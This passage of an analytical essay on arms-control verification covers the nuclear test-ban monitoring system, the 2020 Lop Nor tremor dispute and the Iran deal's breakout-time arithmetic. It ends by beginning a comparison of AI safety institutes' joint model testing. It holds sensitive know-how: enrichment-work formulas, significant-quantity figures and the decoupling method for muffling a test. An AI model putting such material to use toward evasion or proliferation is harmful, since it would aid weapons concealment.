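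Part of their model shows how much detection is enough. If we leave out the discount they apply to future gains, an agreement deters secret cheating when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to acquire the forbidden weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of having the agreement, G is the cheat's gain from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, τ must be at least 22 per cent if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 62.5 per cent if a more skilled state has a 20 per cent chance. The rival must therefore watch a more capable violator much more closely, which exposes more secrets.

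The model assumes that the rival never mistakes innocent behaviour for cheating, but it could easily mistake an earthquake for a nuclear test. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished despite complying. So inspections could also have helped an honest Soviet government clear itself of suspicion.

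Moscow's behaviour fits the theory quite well. According to a secret American paper of 1963, cited in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, the Soviets mainly worried that inspectors travelling inside the country might find targets for a first strike. A secondary Soviet objection was to any independent authority on its territory. Moscow had accepted inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they posed no threat to bases at home, so it did not object to all inspections. The limited treaty of 1963 also fits the theory, because it covered tests that each side expected to detect from outside the other's territory and omitted those whose detection required access.

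The theory does less to explain why the two sides could not settle on five. Dean offered to divide the Soviet Union into earthquake zones and quiet zones, which would have put few monitoring stations, and perhaps few inspections, in the heartland. A government worried only about exposing military sites had good reason to explore that offer, but Kuznetsov continued to offer only two or three automatic stations for the whole country.

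Nancy Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that people use arguments about verification, including inside their own governments, to get the security outcome they already want. Governments agree on how to verify a treaty when the key players at home and abroad want the treaty and think that workable verification will not cost too much. On this view, "adequate" verification is whatever level a large enough coalition will accept. Opponents can block a treaty by demanding more certainty than any instrument provides.

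Some officials in both Washington and Moscow had reasons to test that more inspections or better seismometers would not have removed. Early in Kennedy's presidency, while the three powers were still observing a moratorium on tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense wanted to resume testing because the pause was delaying new weapons. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin justified breaking the moratorium in 1961 by saying that the Americans were ahead in weapons development.

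Coe and Vaynman reply by treating disputes inside a government as honest differences about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. Without the trade-off, they say, both states could adopt whatever level of monitoring the most sceptical group asked for. This assumes that the sceptics would accept a ban once they were sure of catching violations. Gallagher's history ends with evidence against that assumption. The Reagan administration announced that a comprehensive ban was not an American priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, likewise concludes that feasibility was not the main obstacle, and that opponents of a ban presented ordinary uncertainties in monitoring as a fatal flaw.

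The trade-off explains much of Moscow's resistance, while Gallagher's explanation accounts for more of Washington's. A participant's complaint that it cannot see enough may therefore describe a real capability gap, or it may be a respectable way to refuse an agreement. One way to tell is to ask the participant what evidence would satisfy it, then see whether it asks for more after receiving that evidence.

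### The same data for everyone

Coe and Vaynman suggest that rivals can ease the trade-off by using a third party, which gets the access it needs and reports only on compliance. Monitoring of nuclear tests developed in roughly this direction. Pierce Corden recounts that as early as 1958, a Conference of Experts in Geneva outlined a network of seismometers and radioactivity detectors. Politics then delayed the idea for decades.

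In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, a body of government seismologists from East, West and neutral countries. Its members had no mandate to negotiate a test ban, but they worked out how countries could exchange seismic data if one were agreed, then tried it in large exercises that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. At first they mainly exchanged measurements each country had taken from its own recordings. Later they exchanged the recordings themselves, so others could check how a country had interpreted them. When governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they had a working prototype of its monitoring system and people on both sides who had run it together.

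The treaty's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete:

| Type | Number | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Waves through the ground, sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | The same, sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
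| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Detailed analysis of samples |

The treaty's organization in Vienna has certified 307 of its monitoring facilities (CTBTO, 2026). Its data centre combines their signals, lists detected events and shares both the lists and the raw recordings with signatory states. A government with no satellites can therefore examine the same recording from a station in Kazakhstan as the Pentagon can. Because a seismometer records only ground movement, its host reveals much less than it would to a visiting inspector.

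Member states have equal access to the data, but they are not equally able to use it. A state needs trained analysts to question the centre's findings, and many have few or none. The treaty also leaves the final judgment on what an event was to the member states. The drafters thus avoided giving an international office the power to rule that a government had broken the treaty, but small states may not have the staff to judge events themselves.

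The CTBTO says that its system can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is a tenth of the five kilotons that worried US officials in 1963, though the comparison is loose because the older figure allowed for concealment. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any yield, and after earlier reports of very small tests, a CTBTO (2019) advisory group stressed that all signatories understand it this way. Below about 500 tonnes, the shared system may record an event but cannot be relied on to identify it.

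A few states can go further by using national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and intelligence). The United States has its own seismic stations, aircraft that collect radioactive debris, and satellites that photograph test sites and watch for nuclear flashes. It can see new tunnels being dug or cables being laid, and may overhear people discussing them. Most signatories have nothing comparable. Krass notes in SIPRI's *Verification* that states without such means find it unsatisfactory to depend on those that have them, and prefer international monitoring. Under the treaty, a state may use its own technical evidence as well as the shared data to request an inspection. But to win other states' support, it has to show them that evidence, which can reveal its collection methods. Coe and Vaynman call this a "disclosure dilemma", because a state that publishes proof of cheating may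 weaken its ability to catch the next violation.

### A tremor on 22 June 2020

A dispute in 2026 showed how much shared data can settle. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of having carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to NDTV, he said China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", which means setting off an explosive in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The United States also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, according to the abstract of an article by Liang (2026). China denied the charge and called it a pretext for American testing. China had some grounds for suspicion, because DiNanno raised the allegation immediately after mentioning President Trump's announcement about testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses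 China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

The test-ban organization's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that its monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the alleged date, and that further analysis had not changed this finding. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese institute, presents this statement alongside his statement of 17 February. By then another American official, Christopher Yeaw, had said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nor test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 Greenwich time. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

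Floyd then confirmed that the system had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. He said that they were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. His two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first might reasonably have thought that the system had detected nothing.

Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the station in Kazakhstan belongs to the international system. Every signatory could therefore obtain the recordings behind Washington's public seismic evidence. Washington's greater confidence must rest on something else, perhaps satellite images or intercepted messages, or on a different reading of the same recordings. Floyd's positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates from signals this faint can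 be wrong by a long way, so the two events could still have a common source, but the distance does not support the claim of a single explosion.

Independent scientists can at least re-examine the recordings. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, looked for small events from that day using waveform cross-correlation, which searches for signals shaped like those of earlier, known events. He starts with three possibilities: an event was too small for the system to detect, the data centre missed one, or there was none. Cross-correlation can find weak signals that ordinary processing misses and can help locate their sources. It works less well for a test in a new kind of cavity, because there may be no earlier signal to match.

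Even a perfect measurement of the tremor's size would leave its yield, if it was a nuclear test, very uncertain. For explosions in hard rock, a common rule of thumb relates magnitude m to yield Y in kilotons:

$$m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y$$

Without muffling, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes. But in 1966 an American test in a salt cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold, which lowers the magnitude by roughly 1.85. If China achieved the same effect, the yield could have been about 300 times greater, or 1.5 kilotons. That would have required a cavity tens of metres across, and full muffling is harder in practice than in a calculation. Still, the signal is compatible with an ordinary small tremor or mining blast, a very small nuclear test, or a test well above the system's nominal threshold.

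A government without intelligence of its own can therefore conclude that the ground shook twice near Lop Nor, and that no well-coupled explosion of 500 tonnes or more took place there at that time. It cannot confirm or rule out a smaller or muffled test. Its relations with Washington and Beijing will probably influence whom it believes. If Washington shares secret evidence, it may persuade its closest allies, but other governments cannot check that evidence. As a result, even governments that would all object to a proven test are divided.

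The treaty provides for inspections to resolve such disputes, but only after it enters into force. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even once it is in force, an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, so a requesting state would have to persuade governments that cannot judge its evidence for themselves. Inspectors would also need to arrive quickly, because some of the radioactive gases they look for decay within weeks. More than five years after the event, they would have to rely on longer-lived traces, drilling or signs of excavation.

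### When a hidden test is too small to matter

How dangerous this uncertainty is depends on what a state could learn from a hidden test, and that depends on what it already knows. A state building its first bomb would usually want to test the whole device, at a yield of perhaps 10 to 20 kilotons. The monitoring system, which has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, would almost certainly catch it. A test of a few tonnes would teach such a state little, because it would have no results from larger tests for comparison. The state could also choose a simple uranium design like the Hiroshima bomb, which the United States used without a prior full test, and then there would be no test for the system to detect.

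A state that has run many nuclear tests can learn more from a small one than a less experienced state can. A test with a yield of a few tonnes or less can help it check that a warhead will not explode by accident. Tests of several hundred tonnes can help it develop the fission stage that sets off a thermonuclear weapon, since its scientists can fit the results into models built on earlier full-scale explosions. The US National Academy of Sciences similarly concluded in 2002 that the states best able to hide a useful test are those that have tested most. China, with 45 acknowledged tests against more than 1,000 American ones, has enough experience to learn from a small test but fewer old results to use instead. It might therefore gain more than the United States would from the same explosion.

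Tests below 500 tonnes give a newcomer little military advantage, but for an experienced state the harmless level is probably closer to a few tonnes, far below what the shared system can identify. The tests that China allegedly prepared, in the hundreds of tonnes, would fall into the range that matters most. By Paul Nitze's standard of effective verification, one such test might still be tolerable, because it would hardly alter the balance between large arsenals. James Baker, the US secretary of state, later tightened the standard. According to New Paradigms Forum, he wanted to detect patterns of marginal violations even if they posed no immediate risk. A series of small tests would then need to be detected, which strengthens the case for national technical means.

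Participants have time to respond to a violation, because it usually takes years to turn test results into deployed warheads. An experienced rival can respond by resuming its own tests. When Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it was resuming tests, Kennedy ordered underground testing six days later, and an American atmospheric series began the following April. States without a weapons programme cannot respond this way. They may also learn of a violation much later than a state with better intelligence, because that state decides when to tell them. In the Chinese case, they heard the accusation five years and seven months after the event. If new warheads take eight years to develop and deploy, that would leave about two years and five months for a decision and a response.

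Slow change also helps those monitoring the test ban. A 500-tonne explosion is as powerful today as it was in 1996, and seismologists have become better at detecting one. Limits on computing power for AI lack this stability, because algorithms keep improving and so more can be done with the same computing power.

The ban's political fragility is the greater danger. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the United States has talked openly of testing again. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American research organization, lists doubts about verification and domestic pressure to test among the problems that troubled the talks before the moratorium collapsed in 1961, and both are present again. If the United States resumes testing because it interprets a magnitude 2.75 tremor in June 2020 as a Chinese test, other nuclear states are likely to follow, and the ban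 could collapse whether or not that interpretation is correct.

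## The Iran nuclear deal: breakout time and withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators of this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, wanted to give other governments time to react if Iran tried to build a bomb, rather than to make a bomb impossible. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one.

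Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Iran uses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed, to raise the concentration. Because the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material, inspectors have to know how quickly a state could switch from one to the other.

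### A bomb's worth of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

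The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The 2001 edition of its glossary gives these estimates alongside timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should notice a sudden diversion.

| Material | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
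| The same, in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the cheating state has already built all its plants, rehearsed the process and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed for transport and final assembly. The goals allow longer intervals for states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material.

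Critics have disputed both sets of numbers. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, repeated an earlier argument that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. By the estimates he cites, a skilled state could build a 20-kiloton weapon with 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, and an unskilled state could build one with 6 kg or 16 kg. He was also puzzled that inspectors have a month to notice the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in ten days. He thought even a month was too short for diplomats to stop a weapon, because the agency's staff would need longer than that to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

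Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often treat it as one. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states already underfund it. The threshold therefore partly reflects what governments will pay for.

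Arms Control Wonk (2012) raises the opposite objection, that the significant-quantity threshold is too strict for a state that has stopped enriching uranium at 20 per cent. A bomb made from this uranium would need about 400 kg even with a good neutron reflector, compared with 28 kg at 90 per cent, but 125 kg already contains a significant quantity. The threshold is still too lax for a skilled builder with weapons-grade metal.

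### How the limits produced a year

Breakout time, in the Iranian case, meant the time to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. To turn an amount *F* of feed into an amount *P* of product, leaving an amount *D* of depleted waste, a plant must perform

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + D\,V(x_D) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

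where each *x* is the share of uranium-235. Breakout time is the work divided by what the centrifuges can do in a year:

$$T = \frac{W}{N s}$$

with *N* machines that each perform *s* units a year.

One significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing it takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, 1,460 from uranium at 3.67 per cent, 430 from 20 per cent and 110 from 60 per cent. (The first figure assumes that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and the others that it is as rich as natural uranium.) Almost three-quarters of the enrichment work is therefore done by the time uranium is suitable for a power reactor.

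In 2015 Iran had about 18,500 first-generation centrifuges, called IR-1s, about 1,000 better ones and 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas. Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024), a Harvard guide whose text dates from the summer of the agreement, gives a breakout time of two to three months for that position. Three limits changed it:

- Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1s, of which only 5,060 could enrich uranium, for 10 years.
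- It could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium for 15 years.
- It could not enrich above 3.67 per cent for 15 years.

The formula shows how the first two limits worked together. Suppose an IR-1 performs 0.9 units a year and one of the better machines performs four times as many.

| | Old stockpile | 300 kg stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| All 19,500 machines | about 1 month | about 2½ months |
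| 5,060 IR-1s | about 4 months | about 12 months |

The first figure is lower than the official two to three months because the formula leaves out breakdowns and the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. Cutting only the centrifuges would have given a breakout time of about four months, and cutting only the stockpile would have given less than three. With both cuts, Iran's stockpile would have supplied a quarter of the material for a bomb, and its few remaining centrifuges would have had to make the rest from natural uranium.

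Without the limit on enrichment level, the limits on centrifuges and stockpile would have achieved little. If Iran had held its 300 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment, the same 5,060 centrifuges could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about five weeks. At 60 per cent, they would have needed about nine days.

The one-year breakout estimate also depends on the significant quantity, the amount of material a bomb is assumed to need. The estimate falls to less than six months if Iran needed only the 16 kg that Cochran's source gives for an unskilled builder, and to three weeks if it needed only the 5 kg given for a skilled one. The Belfer Center reports that some outside experts thought Iran could cut the year by a few months or more by improving its centrifuges or reinstalling stored ones. But breakout could also have taken longer, because Iran had never produced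 weapons-grade uranium and could not be sure that its plants would work as planned.

The deal handled plutonium more simply. Iran agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to produce just over 1 kg of plutonium a year instead of 6 to 8 kg, and to send the spent fuel abroad.

### Was a year enough?

The text of the deal does not mention a one-year breakout time, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, pointed out in 2024. A one-year breakout time was an American negotiating goal. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later explained that it was meant to leave time for an international response.

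The deal's procedures suggest how long a response would take. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz and could monitor enrichment levels continuously, so a month is a cautious figure for detection. The participants then had up to 35 days to settle a dispute among themselves. Any of them could also go to the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. These two steps together take about two months. As illustrative figures, sanctions might then need six months to change Iran's course, while air strikes might take one month to prepare and carry out.

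| Breakout time | Warning margin with sanctions | Warning margin with air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +3 months | +8 months |
| 2½ months | −6½ months | −1½ months |
| 1 week | about −9 months | about −4 months |

The deal's one-year breakout time left ample time for military force, but it left enough time for sanctions only under an optimistic assumption about how quickly they would work. If sanctions needed a year to work, they would succeed three months too late. Governments could decide faster by going straight to the Security Council, and they could threaten sanctions before imposing them. With a breakout time of one week, daily inspections might still reveal a violation, but only governments that had already decided to strike could act in time.

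### Enough material is not yet a weapon

A state with enough weapons-grade uranium gas still has to convert it to metal, shape the core, assemble the bomb and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, estimates that this takes several months or longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence estimated in 2015 that Iran would need a year for every step except producing the fissile material, and could do that work while it was enriching uranium.

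The deal added nine or ten months to the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for a weapon, but the time it would need to build a finished weapon stayed at about a year. Experts can therefore agree on the figures and still disagree about what the negotiators achieved.

The case for measuring breakout time only until a country has enough material for a bomb is that inspectors can watch an enrichment plant, while the later steps can be done in workshops that nobody may know about. Once the material has left a declared site, other governments may not get another clear warning or know what to bomb. The Arms Control Association replies that a government would be unlikely to risk everything on one untested weapon. If it wanted several, it would need much longer. With the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed, enriching enough material for three bombs would have taken more than three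 years by the formula above.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different periods. While Iran held little enriched uranium, the one-bomb measure exaggerated the danger. Once Iran had a large stock enriched to 60 per cent, enriching enough for a second and third bomb would have taken only days or weeks more, and the steps after enrichment became the main delay.

### Secret sites

The one-year breakout time also applied only if Iran used the plants it had declared. The US government long thought this less likely than a secret programme. An April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service's paper says the breakout concept is politically useful but "does not accurately measure" Iran's weapons capability.

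To build a bomb secretly under the deal, Iran would have needed a secret source of uranium, a conversion plant, an enrichment plant and a metal workshop. The Belfer Center considers such an attempt very unlikely to succeed as long as Western intelligence agencies keep up their work. Intelligence agencies found both Natanz and Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, before Iran had installed centrifuges at either site. The deal also let inspectors track uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge parts for 20, so that Iran could not easily supply a hidden plant.

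But a hidden plant could be small. Cochran quotes an estimate that modern centrifuges producing enough material for one bomb a year would fit into 500 square metres, about the area of two tennis courts, and use very little power.

If inspectors suspected a site, they first had to ask Iran for an explanation, with no time limit. They could then request access, which started a 24-day period: 14 days for talks with Iran, 7 for a decision by the participants and 3 for Iran to comply. Whether 24 days was too long depends on what Iran was hiding. In 2003 it had more than six months to clean up a centrifuge workshop, and inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2004 it bulldozed a suspected research site and built a playground there, and inspectors found nothing.

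According to the Washington Institute, inspectors would discover a breakout at declared plants almost immediately, but a secret breakout might be well advanced before anyone noticed, if anyone did. The 12-month breakout time offered little protection against a secret breakout, since the response might not begin until Iran had finished. How much warning governments got would depend on their own intelligence. The deal was much stronger against open cheating than against hidden cheating, though its monitoring of uranium ore and centrifuge parts narrowed the difference.

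### After the American withdrawal

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding some of the deal's limits. In February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring under the deal, including the checks on centrifuge parts, and left the agency with only its ordinary safeguards rights. That April Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

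| Date | Estimated time to one bomb's worth of material |
|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal | 2–3 months |
| From January 2016, under the deal | about 12 months |
| After April 2021 | a couple of months, reportedly |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | "probably less than one week" |
| Since June 2025 | unclear |

The 2021 figure comes from *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The 2022 and 2025 figures come from the US government. Nearly all of the fall in breakout time had happened by March 2022, less than three years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits.

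Inspectors reported each step, so the failure was in the response rather than in detection. The United States had already reimposed its sanctions when it left the deal, so it had less to threaten Iran with when Iran expanded enrichment. The other participants still hoped to save the deal, and using its harshest penalty would have ended it.

A return to the deal could not have restored the full one-year breakout time. Iran could have diluted or exported its uranium and dismantled its new centrifuges, but its engineers would still have known how to run them. State Department officials accepted that breakout time would by then be less than 12 months even if Iran complied fully.

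For more than three years Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb, but as far as is known it did not try to build one. US intelligence agencies assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building one. Its leaders may have feared an attack, or they may have found it more useful to be close to a weapon than to have one. The warning margin measures a violator's opportunity, not its intentions, so a government that relied on a negative margin alone would have predicted an Iranian bomb by 2023.

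### Strikes, sanctions and a missing stockpile

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States later joined the strikes, and the war lasted 12 days. The inspectors left, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

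In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on a partial return of inspectors, who then visited several undamaged sites. Later that month the UN sanctions came back into force. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the European governments triggered them because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation or accounted for its uranium. The governments' right to restore the sanctions was also due to expire in October. Iran responded by halting the Cairo agreement.

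A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That June, Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons. But inspectors did not regain access to the damaged sites, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years.

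By mid-November 2026 the agency could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* gives the missing amounts as 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. The highly enriched uranium, at 60 per cent, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten significant quantities. The agency has never inspected the new plant at Isfahan and does not know exactly where it is.

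Some evidence suggests that Iran is not close to a bomb. Its foreign minister says the uranium is under rubble and Iran has no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials agree that enrichment has not resumed. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants since June 2025. But satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stores the most enriched material.

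If Iran has a small secret enrichment plant and can reach the missing stock of 60 per cent uranium, that plant would be far more dangerous than it was under the deal. A single group of 164 second-generation centrifuges, the size of a test group that Iran once ran at Natanz, would need about nine years to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but about ten weeks from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent.

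The strikes destroyed or damaged the known plants, which probably widened the margin by lengthening breakout time considerably. They also ended near-daily inspections, which narrowed the margin by lengthening detection time, though nobody can estimate by how much. The margin in late 2026 could be a year or more, or it could be negative, and governments without good intelligence have almost no way to tell which.

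### Capability or commitment

The danger came from the combination of Iran's capability and weak commitment to the deal. Iran's scientists knew how to run centrifuges throughout, but this did not produce a crisis in 2016 and 2017 because the limits held. If the United States had abandoned a similar deal with a country that had no centrifuges, that country would have needed many years to build an enrichment industry, and others could have negotiated again in the meantime. The American withdrawal removed Iran's main reason to observe the limits, and Iran's existing plants and expertise meant that the margin could disappear within a few years.

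Commitment was also weak on paper, because the limits on enrichment capacity began to expire in January 2026 and the deal would have removed them all after 15 years. In the Belfer Center's guide, some contributors expected breakout time to fall back to two or three months by year 15, and others to a few weeks. Even if everyone had complied, the margin would probably have been negative by about 2031. The deal's opponents in Washington had a point about this, but leaving the deal brought Iran to a one-week breakout time almost nine years before 2031, with less monitoring. By contrast, New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, lasted until its expiry date in February 2026, so both sides knew when to prepare for its end.

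Iran shares the responsibility. It chose to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, for which it had no convincing civilian need, and to curtail monitoring, which hurt every other participant as well as the United States. It could have responded more cautiously by keeping the inspectors and breaking only limits that it could quickly return to.

### Who could respond, and how

The participants distrusted one another, so they made the voting rules reflect their unequal strength. A decision to send inspectors to a suspected site needed five of the eight votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union had exactly five, so Russia, China and Iran could not block it even together. After the United States left the institution it had helped design, its four allies would have needed a vote from Russia or China if the threshold stayed at five.

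Snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, protected the West even more strongly. Normally, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the deal, the Council had to vote to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could end it with a single veto. Russia and China gave up their usual power to shield Iran. This allowed fast decisions in a field where political fragility usually slows them. It also made the penalty all or nothing, which suited a flagrant violation better than the small, gradual ones that Iran began in 2019.

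Iran had no comparable remedy. It could complain that another participant had broken its promises, but the last step of the procedure was to reimpose sanctions on Iran. Its only real response was to stop complying, which it reserved the right to do if the sanctions returned. Centrifuges were the one means it had that other governments feared, so Iran expanded its centrifuge program after the United States broke its commitments.

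These differences affected what each side would accept. The United States could organize sanctions or use force, and wanted a year to choose between them. Iran could not match either threat, so it tried to limit what the other side could learn. It accepted inspectors only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. It also did not let inspectors transmit measurements directly to Vienna. Israel had the means to strike and had accepted none of the deal's procedures, so the 35-day and 30-day periods did not bind it.

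The wars have made Iran's fear of exposure much harder to dismiss. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security closely describes Iran's position, because inspectors who locate the uranium would also show Iran's enemies where to strike. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November 2026 that the agency probably wanted access to measure how well American weapons had worked. That may be an excuse, since a government hiding material would say the same. But Iran has also told the agency that inspections cannot resume under the threat of further attacks, and JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* quotes Iran's complaint about President Trump's public threats against its nuclear facilities.

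Grossi has proposed that inspectors return in small steps. Each step would immediately disadvantage Iran by revealing a little more about what survived, while the US could easily withdraw a promise not to attack. In the same week, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that severe economic pressure on Iran had made military action unnecessary. His statement eases the immediate threat but offers Iran no relief in return for letting the inspectors back in.

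## AI safety institutes: joint testing with unequal skill and access

Under the Iran deal, inspectors had an agreed right to enter the plants they monitored. Most of the government institutes that test AI models have no right to access them and depend on developers' permission. The institutes also differ greatly in their ability to test a model once they have access.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set out to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced systems and suggest remedies, according to their founding statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). A year later they renamed it the International Network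 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents good measurement mainly as a way to build public trust so that people will adopt AI. Under either name, the network could not order a company to submit a model or stop a release.

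The members are partners, as NATO members were over Kosovo. Their main shared adversary is an outsider, such as a criminal group or hostile state that uses a capable model to break into computer networks. The table compares six of the members.

| Member | Part in the three joint exercises | Access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Means of getting a model from its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
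| United Kingdom | Ran tests in all three; led the cyber tests | Yes, for testing | Voluntary cooperation |
| United States | Co-led the first, advised on the second, absent from the third | Developer briefed several agencies | Voluntary cooperation, but it can also block exports |
| Singapore | Ran tests in all three; led most of the language work | No | Voluntary cooperation |
| Japan | Co-led the second; translated, judged answers and ran some tests | No | Voluntary cooperation |
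| EU AI Office | Ran cyber tests in the third | No | Legal powers since August 2026 |
| Kenya | Wrote fraud tasks; translated and judged answers in Kiswahili | No | Voluntary cooperation |

Budgets are harder to compare, but governments' initial announcements give a rough idea of the spread. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. The US Congress gave the American institute $10 million in 2024, and Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. These sums are out of date, but the order may still hold. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the strongest testers are not in the United States, which hosts most of the leading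 developers.

A member can also bring in skill from outside. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia drew on researchers from five outside organizations for the second exercise, including a university institute and a security company. It could not have obtained access to an unreleased model this way.

### The joint exercises

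The first exercise, in October and November 2024, was a trial run. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public question sets. One consisted of school mathematics problems and another of reading questions, some of which had no answer. The members knew that these tests were probably too easy to tell them much about the model, and wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same result. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores:

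| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, before correction | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
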